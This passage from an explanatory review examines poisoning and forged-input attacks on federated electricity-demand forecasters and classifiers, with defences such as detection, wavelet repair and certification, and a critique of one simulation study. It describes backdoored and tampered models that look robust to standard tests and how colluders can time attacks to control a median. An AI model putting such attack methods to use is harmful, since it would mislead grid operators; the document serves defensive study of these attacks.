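Each specialist outputs a probability that the window is forged, and a coordinating network accepts or rejects the window. All seven train together by reinforcement learning (trial and error) with a shared reward. The reward rises when a rejection avoids a forecast error and falls with missed attacks, false alarms and slow checks.

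Shi and colleagues tested two attacks. One estimates the forecaster's gradients by querying it, and the other generates realistic-looking abnormal sequences. The table gives F1 scores for detectors built around two forecasting models. F1 combines the share of forgeries caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Data | Query attack: TimeLLM | Query attack: TimesFM | Generated sequences: TimeLLM | Generated sequences: TimesFM |
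|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regions | 0.992 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Romania | 0.991 | 0.778 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Single customers | 0.920 | 0.788 | 0.984 | 0.946 |

The TimeLLM version scored above 0.91 everywhere. The two scores just under 0.79 are less impressive than they look, because a detector that rejected everything would score 0.67 when half of the windows were forged, as they were in the single-customer tests. The anomaly detector built into a commercial forecasting service never scored above 0.32.

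Forgeries would be much rarer in practice than in these tests. In a separate comparison, the best version caught 96.2% of forgeries and rejected 2.2% of clean windows. At those rates, if one window in 1,000 were forged, only about one alarm in 24 would be genuine. Reinforcement learning contributed little in that comparison, since an ordinary supervised network given the same kinds of evidence had an F1 of 0.951, against 0.965 with reinforcement learning.

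### Smoothing out the forgery

To repair an input, the system uses a wavelet transform to separate the signal into a slow trend and several layers of finer detail. It then shrinks the detail, which may contain much of a forgery, and reconstructs the signal.

The simplest wavelet works on pairs of readings. In the earlier linear example, the attacker changed two successive readings from 0.8 and 1.0 kWh to 0.7 and 1.1. Each differs from their average, 0.9, by 0.2. Shrinking that difference by 0.1 restores the true readings of 0.8 and 1.0. But if the attacker had raised both readings by 0.1, to 0.9 and 1.1, the same step would have produced two readings of 1.0, keeping the false increase in the average and removing the real rise in demand between them.

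The amount of shrinking is therefore critical. For each rejected window, the system searches up to 10,000 clean windows from the same user's past for the closest match. It then chooses how much to shrink at each of four levels of detail so that the repaired window is as close as possible to that match. If the closest match is too different, a gate blocks the repair and the system uses a persistence forecast instead, which carries recent demand forward.

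Shi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance from the true readings, relative to how much those readings vary. Repair reduced it by 35% to 83%. The largest percentage drop, from 11.5 to 1.9, was on US regional data with generated sequences. Every repaired input still scored above 1, the score of a flat line at the true average. The single-customer figures are hard to interpret. In one case distortion fell from 519,363 to 203,884, and the values are probably this large because the true readings in some windows barely varied.

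Forecasts recovered more with TimeLLM than with TimesFM. Their distance from the forecast based on clean readings fell by 39% to 89% with TimeLLM and by 9% to 45% with TimesFM.

Even the lowest distortion in the test, 2.4, corresponds to forged changes about one and a half times as large as the normal variation in demand, unless a few nearly flat windows dominate the average. An attacker who made smaller changes would do less damage per forecast but might escape the detector. Under the threat model, the attacker knows how the defence works, but neither attack in the test was adapted to evade it.

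Repair also depends on having the right history. The next table covers windows that the detector rejected. "Harm" is the share of repairs that increased the forecast error by more than 1%.

| Clean history available | Drop in distortion | Harm | Rejected windows repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user, 10,000 windows | 61.8% | 2.1% | 94.2% |
| Same user, 100 windows | 50.9% | 4.6% | 86.0% |
| Another user | 45.6% | 6.8% | 78.4% |
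| Same user, different season | 42.8% | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| Same user, rare event | 29.4% | 9.7% | 55.1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repair was weakest during rare events, when an accurate forecast may matter most. The gate switched the system to its fallback in 45% of the rejected rare-event windows. Under ordinary conditions, harm would have been 5.4% without the gate. The gate cut that harm by more than half and reduced repair only slightly.

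Shi and colleagues do not report how accurate the fallback is. It may lose little accuracy 15 minutes ahead, because repeating the last reading beat FedAvg in the test by Das and colleagues. A day ahead, repeating a single value misses the evening peak, so yesterday's demand would be a better substitute. Either way, the repeated values have to predate the forgery. An attacker could also send obvious forgeries to keep the operator on the cruder forecast.

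Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. The paper compares this with a 16-millisecond limit for control messages in substations. That limit includes transmission time, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send the message, though an hourly demand forecast doesn't need to be nearly that fast.

The full system also includes a language-model agent that searches device logs for hostile commands and disrupted communications that could indicate an intrusion at the virtual power plant. On simulated logs, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days. People review its findings before anyone acts on them.

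### Moving the defence to the meters

Shi and colleagues' system is not federated, and its operator sees every raw reading. An operator with that access has less reason to use federated training. However, the defence does not change the forecaster's weights, so in principle it could be added to a federated model too.

Repair is the easier part to move onto the meter. It needs only the user's own clean history, which a federated meter already stores. A meter is far slower than a workstation, but it has half an hour between readings to do the work. New meters would start with no history and rely on the fallback. If an attacker has been altering a meter's records for months, the "clean" windows are forged as well, and repair would pull genuine readings towards them. An attacker who fully controls the meter can skip the repair, so local repair mainly protects against forgeries that come from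 elsewhere, such as a false weather feed or a tampered sensor.

The detector is harder to move to a federated setting because it learned from labelled clean and forged windows gathered in one place. Homes could train it through federated learning, but hostile clients could then poison it along with the forecaster. They would also receive a copy of the detector and could tune their forgeries until it classified them as clean, which the query-only attackers in the tests could not do. Telila and colleagues tested federated detectors of abnormal consumption and found them vulnerable to attackers with such white-box access.

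## What does an attacker gain by combining poisoning with evasion?

An attacker who can both poison the training and forge later inputs might use the poisoning to make the shared model more sensitive to forged readings, so that small changes do more damage once the model is in use. The poisoning would not need to spoil any forecasts by itself. How much poisoning can increase this sensitivity is an open question for federated learning in general, and most of the relevant experiments concern classifiers.

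### A weakness that clean data hardly reveal

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the combination could work. Suppose a forecaster's only inputs are the last two half-hourly readings, and demand changes little from one to the next. Model A gives both readings a weight of 0.5. Model B gives the last reading a weight of 2 and the one before it a weight of −1, so its forecast repeats the latest change.

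| Last reading, previous reading (kWh) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00 (true) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00, 0.98 (true) | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 1.10, 1.10 (forged) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.10, 0.90 (forged) | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The two models make almost the same forecasts on true readings. But the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 for model A and 3 for model B, so an attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.1 kWh can shift A's forecast by at most 0.10 kWh and B's by at most 0.30 kWh.

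In a linear model, the part of the damage that needs both attacks can be written down exactly. If poisoning changes the weights from w to w + v, and evasion changes the inputs from x to x + δ, the forecast moves by

v·x + w·δ + v·δ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The first term is the effect of poisoning alone and the second is the effect of evasion alone. The third exists only if the attacker does both. In the last row of the table, v is (1.5, −1.5) and δ is (0.1, −0.1), so the first two terms are zero and the whole 0.30 kWh comes from the third.

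Later training on clean data would be slow to repair this fault, because clean data tightly constrain the sum of the two weights but barely constrain their difference. With readings like 1.00 and 0.98, plain gradient descent corrects the difference about 10,000 times more slowly than the sum. Local retraining, which repaired the poisoned forecasters of Sievers and colleagues, might therefore leave this kind of weakness in place. A common penalty on large weights would help more, because the squared weights add up to 0.5 in model A and 5 in model B. Adversarial training would also favour A.

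The disguise works only while successive readings are close. If a kettle raises a home's reading from 0.6 to 1.0 kWh, model A forecasts 0.8 and model B forecasts 1.4. An ordinary validation test on household data would therefore probably expose B. The total load of a district or a country is much smoother. Temperature forecasts for neighbouring cities, which the Swiss forecasting models that Chen, Tan and Zhang attacked used as inputs, also move closely together.

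### Planning both attacks at once

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, optimised the two attacks jointly on image classifiers. The attacker wants a particular image to receive a particular wrong label, t, and may alter both the image x and the model's weights θ:

min over θ of the average over target images of [ min over x of loss(x, t; θ) ]

The loss is small when the model gives the altered image x the label the attacker wants. One constraint keeps x close to the original image, and another keeps the altered model's outputs on other images close to those of the unaltered model. The attacker controls both the image and the model, so both steps minimize the loss. In adversarial training, the defender instead trains the model to minimize the maximum loss an attacker can cause by changing the input.

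The procedure alternates between altering the image slightly against the current model and retraining the model on the original data mixed with copies of the altered image. It usually settles within 20 repetitions. Pang and colleagues ran it on four image datasets: everyday objects in low and in higher resolution, skin lesions, and traffic signs. In each, they picked 1,000 test images as targets and measured collateral damage as the model's mistakes on the remaining test images.

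In experiments on images, a small amount of one attack replaced a large amount of the other. On traffic signs, the collateral damage of poisoning fell by more than 48% when the attacker was also allowed 5% of the image change that evasion alone would need. In the other direction, accepting 10% of the collateral damage of a pure poisoning attack reduced the necessary image change by 37% on low-resolution images of objects.

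These percentages describe reductions in accuracy losses that were often tiny. Poisoning alone, continued until the model was 90% confident of the wrong label, lowered accuracy on other images by 0.12% for low-resolution objects, 0.27% for traffic signs, 1.62% for skin lesions and 3.83% for higher-resolution objects. Halving the traffic-sign loss would preserve about an eighth of a percentage point of accuracy.

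The gain in strength matters more. On skin lesions, with each attack held to a fifth of its full size, evasion alone brought the model's confidence in the wrong diagnosis to about 0.25, and poisoning alone brought it to about 0.4. The joint attack raised it above 0.8, more than the 0.65 expected if the two effects simply added up.

Pang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a geometric model. Poisoning makes the boundary between two labels bulge outwards until it reaches the target, and every other image inside the bulge also gets the wrong label. If the attacker moves the target part of the way towards the boundary, a shallower bulge is enough. In their formula, the volume of a shallow bulge is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2, where d is the number of inputs. Moving the target a tenth of the way would then cut the collateral damage by about 23% with four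 inputs and by about 92% with 48. Images have many thousands of inputs, so they especially favour the attacker.

A joint attack can also split its traces between the input and the model. On the higher-resolution objects, as the attacker relied more on changing the image, one input detector's success rate rose from 17% to 53%, while that of a detector that looks for distortions in the model fell from 63% to 44%. On the low-resolution objects, an intermediate mix of the two methods lowered the success rates of two input detectors to 29% and 43% and that of the model detector to 29%. A defender who ran all three would catch more attacks than with any one alone. If the detectors failed independently, at least one would raise an alarm in about 71% of cases, though the two input detectors probably miss many of the same altered images.

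Adversarial retraining of the poisoned models stopped ordinary evasion far more often than it stopped the joint attack. On skin lesions, ordinary PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time after retraining, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with changes one thirtieth as large. (The difference is two orders of magnitude according to the paper's text, but the limits in its table are 0.03 and 0.001.) Ordinary PGD was allowed changes 15 times as large as the joint attack's for the low-resolution objects and four times as large for the higher-resolution ones. The two attacks had the same limit for traffic signs.

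All of this assumes an attacker who supplies the entire model, for example by publishing a pretrained network that a company then adopts. An attacker who controls one meter supplies only one update among many. Blanchard and colleagues proved that such an attacker can still dictate the result under plain averaging, but a robust aggregation rule would limit how far they could move the weights towards their target.

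### A tampered model that looks robust

*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) studies a federated version of the problem. The clients train adversarially, the server takes the median of their updates, and hostile clients try to introduce a model that only seems to resist forged inputs.

The server drew five of the 500 clients at random for each round, and 175 of the 500 were hostile. A median of five tolerates two hostile clients. Although only 35% of clients were hostile, about 23% of draws contain three or more of them by chance, which is enough to control the median. The attackers waited for one of these rounds near the end of training. Even with 10% of clients hostile, about 0.8% of rounds would have a hostile majority, which gives a better than even chance of at least one in 100 rounds. Drawing more clients per round makes such a majority much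 rarer.

Zizzo and colleagues tried two kinds of tampering. The first saturates the model's outputs so that its gradients round to zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on those gradients, so a defender who tests the model with PGD finds few damaging input changes, while an attacker who knows about the saturation can recover the gradients and find many. The second plants a backdoor that responds to a faint pattern of stripes.

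As a defence, the server certifies the model against altered inputs. It passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network, rather than testing altered inputs one at a time, and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. If the correct label scores highest throughout that range, no allowed change can alter the classification. The table shows the share of images that each model classified correctly and the share that the server could certify against very small changes.

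| Images | Model | Clean | Attacked with PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Digits | Hidden slopes | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Digits | Backdoor | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Objects | Honest | 72.7% | 40.2% | 60.0% |
| Objects | Hidden slopes | 78.4% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Objects | Backdoor | 74.7% | 32.5% | 41.0% |

Three of the four tampered models look more robust than the honest ones on the usual test, but certification distinguishes all four from the honest models. The server would probably have rejected the backdoored object model even without certification, because it rejects a round if any accuracy score falls below 90% of its previous value, and 32.5% is about 81% of 40.2%.

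Certification would work well for a linear forecaster. At true readings of 1.00 and 1.00, it gives model A a range of 0.90 to 1.10 kWh and model B a range of 0.70 to 1.30 kWh, which shows the difference between them. In a deep network, the calculated range is wider than the true one. At the full strength of change used in training, the server could not certify the honest model on any digit image, even though that model classified 92% correctly under PGD. Zizzo and colleagues therefore also track a certified loss, which measures how far the guarantee falls short. On digit images at full strength, this loss was about 33 for the honest model, 202 for the backdoored model and 44,000 for the model with hidden slopes.

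They also gave the attacker the exact images the server would certify. The attacker then tried to produce a model that seemed hard to fool on those images but was still easy to fool on others. For digits, the attempt to match the certified loss stalled at 500 images after 72 hours of computation, but the server checked 1,000. For objects, the attempt produced no working model. As the number of certified images grew, the attacker's model actually became harder to fool.

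The server accepts a change in certified loss of up to 10% per round, assuming that hostile clients join at random and can't push the model slowly in one direction over many rounds. But smart meters stay installed for years, and many federated designs repeatedly select the same ones. A loss that grew by 10% every round would be almost seven times as high after 20 rounds, an increase larger than the gap between the honest digit model and the backdoored one. Comparing each round with a fixed early reference, as well as with the previous round, would prevent this gradual attack. The server would also need its own load records for certification, and these would have to resemble the clients' data.

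### Forged inputs as poison

An attacker can also combine the two attacks more simply, by using evasion methods to create poisoned training data. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) tested this on models that identify how a radio signal encodes its information. Ten devices held 45,000 training signals of ten types between them. From round 25, three hostile devices used a version of FGSM against the current shared model to alter all their own signals, kept the true labels, and trained on the altered signals. The server combined the devices' updates using a plain weighted average.

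The table shows roughly how much accuracy the shared model lost on clean signals with each type of poison. The results for added noise and FGSM changes are for the stronger of two settings.

| Poison | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | 5% | 4% |
| Random noise | 14% | 13% |
| FGSM changes | 31% | 17% |

Damage grew in step with the hostile share of devices. With one hostile device in ten, the FGSM loss was 11% on IID data and 5% on non-IID data. Four hostile devices did much less harm in a larger network, with the loss on IID data falling from over 30% among ten devices to 10% among 25.

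The changes were large, although Wang and colleagues describe them as imperceptible because they look like ordinary radio noise. By the paper's definitions, the stronger changes carried about 65% as much power as the signal, and the weaker ones about 47%. On that scale, a typical change to a meter's record would be 70% to 80% of a typical reading, and many of the forged values would fail a plausibility check.

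Differences between clients reduced the damage here, although they help colluders hide from a robust aggregation rule. The two findings are compatible because the plain average used here has no filter to hide from. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to each non-IID device holding only three types of signal, which meant it could distort the model's classifications of only those types. Household data offer less of this protection because every home has records for every hour of the day, although a home without solar panels could do little to distort a solar forecast.

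The experiment measured accuracy on clean signals but did not test whether poisoning made the model easier to evade. It may have made evasion harder, because the hostile devices trained on altered inputs with true labels, as adversarial training does, but to excess. Their poison could therefore have reduced accuracy while adding some resistance to evasion. An attacker who wanted to prepare for later evasion would need a different kind of poison.

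Other federated experiments also use forged inputs in training. In *CASCADENCE*, which proposes a layered defence, 20% of the clients apply PGD changes during training. Telila and colleagues poisoned their detectors of abnormal consumption with forged days of data. Zhang and Sikdar's attacker instead uses the shared power-quality classifier it receives each round to guide a generator of fake training data, which produces types of disturbance that the compromised nodes have never recorded.

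### Electricity thieves who help to train the detector

The closest evidence from the grid concerns electricity theft. Customers who hack their meters report less than they use, and the utility runs a classifier on the readings to catch them. A careful thief chooses false readings that the classifier will accept, which is an evasion attack. If the utility trains the classifier by federated learning, the same customer also takes part in training, so a single hacked meter gives access to both training and detection. The customer also profits directly from a weaker detector.

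*Novel Evasion Attacks Against Adversarial Training Defense for Smart Grid Federated Learning* showed that theft detectors trained by ordinary federated learning are vulnerable to evasion, with both IID and non-IID consumption data. Adversarial training countered the evasion effectively when every participant was honest, but the protection failed when some participants cheated during that training.

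The cheating took three forms, which the paper calls Distillation, No-Adversarial-Sample-Training and False-Labeling. Distillation also produced the models with hidden slopes in the experiment by Zizzo and colleagues. The second form leaves the altered examples out of training. It is hard to police because training on those examples takes much more computation, and a server that receives only weights could not distinguish an attacker from a meter that skipped them just to save computation.

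Bondok, Badr and colleagues (2025) presented a stronger version in *Securing Smart Grid Federated Learning Against Advanced Evasion Attacks*. Their hostile clients do train on altered examples, but they create them with different techniques from those the honest clients use, which lets them influence what the model learns to resist. The attack significantly raised the success rate of later evasion on real consumption data.

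Bondok and colleagues propose a defence that combines adversarial training, median-based filtering and an ensemble of models whose outputs are combined. They report that it strengthened the detectors against evasion. The combination makes sense for a two-stage attack because a median limits the influence of a malicious minority, and a forged input tuned to one model in the ensemble may fail on the others. But an ensemble increases the training and communication required for every meter, and if the median is taken over clients' updates, it remains vulnerable to collusion.

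In *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid*, Bondok, Badr and colleagues study a related threat to electricity-theft detectors, in which hostile clients plant a backdoor by training on crafted low-consumption data.

### From verdicts to megawatts

Success rates against theft detectors can't be read as forecast errors because the two measure different things. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* cites an earlier experiment that applied one variant of FGSM to a power-quality classifier and a load forecaster. The attack misled the classifier on more than 70% of altered inputs. Small changes to inputs such as temperature settings and occupancy lowered the forecaster's accuracy by 10%, which is a serious loss for a forecaster.

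The geometric argument by Pang and colleagues doesn't carry over to forecasting either, because it depends on a boundary between labels. The third term in the linear formula does, because poisoning can make a forecaster more sensitive to input changes in directions where clean data rarely vary. Forged inputs can then use those directions to shift the forecast further.

The attacker's access to the inputs limits the gain, even in a forecast for a whole area. Suppose a utility applies model A to the combined readings of 1,000 homes that each use 1 kWh per half-hour, and 50 compromised meters change their readings by 0.1 kWh each in the directions that shift the forecast most. The forecast moves by 5 kWh, or 0.5%. With model B it moves by 15 kWh, or 1.5%. The poisoning triples the effect, but the total is still small because the attacker controls only 5% of the readings. A forged weather feed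 would reach every forecast at once, so a model poisoned to overreact to temperature would be more dangerous than one poisoned to overreact to meter readings.

An attacker with enough influence to turn model A into model B could also do harm by poisoning alone. Raising both weights to 0.55, for instance, would make every forecast 10% too high, but the utility would soon notice. Combining the attacks lets the attacker keep the model accurate until a chosen moment and then make the forecast either too high or too low. The midday backdoor that Sievers and colleagues tested was tied to a fixed time of day and gave the attacker no choice of direction.

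Backdoors triggered by a pattern in the inputs give the attacker the same control over timing. *Secure yet fragile* reports that, in federated learning on medical images, triggered inputs misled models trained with FedAvg up to 100% of the time. A method that keeps part of each client's model private stopped the backdoor completely on one dataset but left models highly vulnerable on another, so personalisation can't be relied on to protect forecasters.

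To measure how much the combination adds in demand forecasting, an experiment has to run the same forecaster in four conditions: without an attack, with poisoning alone, with evasion alone and with both. The gain from combining is then

error(both) − error(poisoning) − error(evasion) + error(neither)

In the two-weight illustration, with true demand and both true readings at 1.00 and the best forgery against each model, this comes to 0.30 − 0 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.20 kWh. A study that reports only the error under both attacks can't show whether either attack made the other worse. Wahyud's simulation subjected a federated model to both kinds of attack.

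## What did the simulation of both attacks on an edge-based grid find?

Wahyud simulated 50 edge devices that train one shared model on synthetic energy data, and attacked the model either during training (injection) or in use (evasion). With a filter on the devices' updates, the reported accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.71 under injection and from 0.38 to 0.68 under evasion. Wahyud says earlier research has not covered coordinated injection and evasion, but no simulated attacker used both, and Wahyud leaves simultaneous attacks to future work.

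### Set-up and main results

The synthetic data include power consumption, voltage, frequency and equipment status, with seasonal and regional patterns that make the clients' data non-IID. Wahyud first trained the model for 100 rounds without an attack to set a baseline, then attacked it at three intensities. Each result comes from five runs with different random seeds.

The defence is a variant of FedAvg in which the server gives a client's update less weight the further it lies from the rest. The paper contains no formula for the weights and doesn't describe how the attackers produced their falsified updates or forged inputs, so nobody could reproduce the experiment from it.

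| Scenario | Accuracy: FedAvg | Accuracy: with filter | Robustness index: FedAvg | Robustness index: with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.04 |
| Injection | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Evasion | 0.38 ± 0.09 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.07 |

Wahyud mentions paired t-tests but doesn't report their results. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, each gain in accuracy from the filter is about six times its standard error, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Wahyud's claim that evasion is the more damaging attack is much less certain, because accuracy under the two attacks differs by only 0.07 without the filter and 0.03 with it, roughly one standard error in each case.

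### Accuracy at what?

Wahyud doesn't say what the model predicts and reports neither the RMSE nor the MAPE, which most textbooks recommend for judging forecasts, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. If "accuracy" means 100% minus the MAPE, as it does for Banerjee and colleagues, the unprotected model's accuracy of 0.38 under evasion means a MAPE of 62%. But Wahyud describes evasion as causing wrong classifications, so the model may be a classifier, perhaps of equipment status. If so, 0.38 would be worse than guessing between two equally common classes but much better than guessing among ten. In either case, the accuracy can't be converted into an error in megawatts.

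The robustness index is meant to measure how well a model keeps its accuracy under attack, relative to the baseline. Dividing the filtered model's accuracy under injection by its accuracy without an attack gives 0.71 / 0.92 = 0.77, but the table lists 0.62. Without an attack, the ratio would have to be 1, but the table lists 0.90 and 0.89.

Several of the headline figures also conflict with the results:

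- Wahyud gives the improvements in accuracy as 22% for injection and 23% for evasion. The differences are 26 and 30 percentage points, and the relative gains are 58% and 79%.
- According to the abstract, the index stayed above 0.62 while baseline approaches showed "complete degradation". Under evasion it was 0.58, which counts as poor on Wahyud's own scale, and the unprotected model still scored 0.42 and 0.35.
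- The abstract credits the filter with cutting the attacks' impact by about 34%, a figure that the paper never derives. The accuracies in the table imply a larger cut. Injection cost the unprotected model 52% of its accuracy and the filtered one 23%, a reduction of 56%, and the figure for evasion is the same.

Wahyud recommends the filter for devices with little computing power but reports no running time, memory use or network traffic.

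### A steady decline with no breaking point

A second set of results varies the strength of the attack and the share of clients compromised. The method section gives a range of 10% to 40% for that share, but the results run to 100%:

| Compromised share | Low intensity (0.2) | Medium intensity (0.5) | High intensity (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
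| 40% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Wahyud calls these values resilience without saying which attack they describe, but still concludes from the same analysis that evasion creates larger weak areas than injection.

The values in each column fall almost linearly, all within about 0.02 of a straight line from the first to the last. This is odd for a filter that compares each update with the others. Once coordinated attackers outnumber the honest clients, the honest updates are the ones that deviate, and the filter should start to favour the attackers. Manzoor's clustering rule, by contrast, failed sharply when half the clients were hostile. When every client is compromised, there are no honest updates left to favour, but the score at low intensity is still 0.58.

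An even decline could occur if each attacker added its own random noise, or if the score were averaged over all clients while a growing share of them received forged inputs. In either case, the decline would not show how well the filter works against colluding clients.

How this table relates to the main results is also unclear. The nine cells within the stated range of 10% to 40% average 0.74, well above the robustness scores of 0.62 and 0.58, so the main results presumably come from stronger or wider attacks than that range covers. Wahyud offers the table as guidance for deployment, but an operator can't apply it without knowing what an intensity of 0.2 means in kilowatt-hours or any other unit.

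### How could a filter on updates stop forged inputs?

The injection result is plausible because a falsified update far from the rest receives less weight. Husnoo and colleagues found that sign voting, which also limits extreme updates, protected a forecaster trained on household data.

The evasion result has no such explanation, because in Wahyud's own account evasion comes after aggregation, when the filter has already run. With no attack on training, the filter changed accuracy by only 0.01, so the two models were about equally good on true inputs. That makes it hard to see why one scored 0.38 on forged inputs and the other 0.68. Xiong and colleagues treat robust aggregation as a remedy for poisoning and consider adversarial training the only effective defence against evasion so far.

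An experiment on images comes closer to isolating the effect of the aggregation rule. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) trained models adversarially with 51 clients and then replaced the plain average with one of three robust rules. With no hostile clients, switching rules raised accuracy on forged images by at most two percentage points, and in one case lowered it by nine. Wahyud, by contrast, reports a gain of 30 points without adversarial training.

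The forged readings may also have entered the training data. Wahyud rates stability, meaning how consistent the model updates are from round to round, as high without an attack, medium under injection and medium-low under evasion. Forging the inputs of a finished model couldn't have lowered that score, because it can't change how the model was trained. However, Wahyud writes elsewhere that evasion caused "no significant changes in the training dynamics". If the forged readings did enter the training data, the filter would have had something to remove, but the experiment would have tested a second kind of poisoning. Alternatively, the simulation may have tuned the forgeries to the unprotected model and reused them on the filtered one, where they would probably work less well.

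The literature Wahyud cites doesn't help. Wahyud cites *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2021), which is about training on non-IID data, for the claim that statistical analysis can pick out malicious updates. The reference for the claim that earlier studies rely on static datasets is a case study of employee performance at a company in Jakarta.

The study shows only that, in one synthetic simulation, a filter that gave less weight to unusual updates preserved much of a model's accuracy under an unspecified training attack, with almost no loss of accuracy when nobody attacked. It provides no sound evidence that the filter resists evasion, and none about combined attacks or the size of forecast errors.

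### Earlier experiments that crossed the two attacks

Only a few studies had examined poisoning and evasion together when *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) surveyed the field. A later one, *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024), studied an alarm for falsified commands to solar panels and batteries on the grid. A linear model uses the local load and a device's limits to predict the command the device should receive, and the alarm goes off if the real command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. The researchers ran each combination of three poisoning strengths and three evasion strengths ten times.

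When fitting the model, their defence penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so poisoned records affect the result less. It then sets the threshold using 200 labelled records that the attacker can't alter. With 30% of the other training records heavily poisoned, the defence raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.6% against the smallest falsified commands and from 83.5% to 92.9% against the largest.

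For the ordinary alarm, the crossed design gave no clear sign that the attacks strengthen each other. Going from the mildest to the heaviest poisoning lowered its accuracy by about ten points against both the smallest and the largest falsifications, and by 15 points against those in between. Every combination included both attacks, so the experiment can't show what either does alone. It also didn't involve federated learning or forecasting.

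The image experiment by Zizzo and colleagues does include all four conditions. On handwritten digits, with the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, accuracy was 99.0% without an attack, 94.0% with poisoning alone, 92.8% with evasion alone and 46.2% with both. Poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 5 points and evasion alone by 6, but together they lowered it by 53, about 42 more than the sum of the separate losses. On pictures of clothing, the joint loss exceeded the sum by only 3.5 points. In both cases, attackers controlled 24 of the 51 clients, far more than a utility would expect.

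### A two-by-two test for demand forecasting

A test of Wahyud's question needs to run the same four conditions on real households and measure the error in kilowatt-hours. The attacker could control ten of 100 meters during training. The forecaster should use a temperature feed shared by all homes, so that forged inputs reach the honest homes too. The attacker may alter each temperature by up to 1°C.

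| | True temperatures | Forged temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| **All clients honest** | RMSE₀₀ | RMSE₀₁ |
| **Ten clients poison the training** | RMSE₁₀ | RMSE₁₁ |

The gain from combining the attacks, which statisticians call the interaction, is then

RMSE₁₁ − RMSE₁₀ − RMSE₀₁ + RMSE₀₀

Both cells of the bottom row must use the same poisoned model. The attacker should design the poison to make the model overreact to temperature. The forgeries must stay within the same 1°C limit in both rows, but the attacker should recalculate them for each model. Only the honest homes' errors should count, both for single homes and for their total demand.

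Suitable consumption data already exist. A project led by UK Power Networks recorded half-hourly consumption in 5,567 London homes between November 2011 and February 2014, and recruited them as a balanced sample of Greater London. The Australian records that Sievers and colleagues and Husnoo and colleagues used, Ausgrid's *Solar home electricity data*, are less suitable because they come only from homes with solar panels. Ausgrid also warns that these homes don't represent its customers and that it removed homes with unusually high or low consumption. Each home should be a separate client, without the shuffling that Husnoo and colleagues used.

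About 1,100 of the London homes were on an experimental tariff in 2013, with prices that changed at a day's notice and ranged from 4p to 67p per kilowatt-hour. The main test should leave them out. *Low Carbon London smart meter data (refactored)* already excludes them and keeps 4,443 homes, but it covers only 2013, so training on a full year and testing on the next would require the original files. The excluded homes would be useful in a second test, as honest clients whose demand changes abruptly when the price does. If the filter gave them less weight, it would be treating a response to prices as an attack.

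### Reading the interaction

Clinical trials of two treatments often use two-by-two designs, and the formula above is standard in those trials. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, point out that the result depends on the scale. If two treatments don't interact when their effects are added, they do interact when their effects are multiplied.

With RMSE too, whether the combined attack has an extra effect depends on the scale. Suppose the error is 0.10 kWh without an attack, 0.12 with poisoning alone and 0.15 with evasion alone. If the increases add up, the error under both attacks should be 0.17. If each attack raises the error by a fixed percentage, it should be 0.18. If the attacks cause unrelated errors, their squares add up and the RMSE should be about 0.164. A measured value of 0.175 would count as an extra effect on the first and third scales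 but not on the second. The researchers should choose a scale before they see the results and report all four measured errors, so that others can check the result on the other scales.

Walter and Belo add that such trials are often too small to detect interactions. The interaction is calculated from four averages, so its standard error is twice that of one average if the four are independent. If the RMSE varies by 0.01 kWh from run to run, five runs per condition give a standard error of about 0.009 kWh, which is too large to detect an extra effect of 0.01 kWh. Twenty runs per condition would halve the standard error. Using the same homes and random seeds in all four conditions should reduce it further, because some of the variation would cancel out.

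The test takes less computation than it might seem, because evasion doesn't require retraining. Each run trains two models, one honest and one poisoned, and both then forecast from true and forged temperatures. Twenty runs need 40 trainings. Repeating them with a robust aggregation rule, with adversarial training and with both would bring the total to 160. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggested combining the two defences in this way. The case with evasion alone would show whether a filter on updates can protect a model from forged inputs. Some of the code may already exist, since Zhang and colleagues have published FedGridShield, an open-source collection of attacks and defences for federated learning on the grid.

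## What does a distorted forecast do to the grid?

A wrong forecast does physical harm only when a person or a controller acts on it. The amount of harm depends on who uses the forecast, how much power they control and how soon they discover the mistake.

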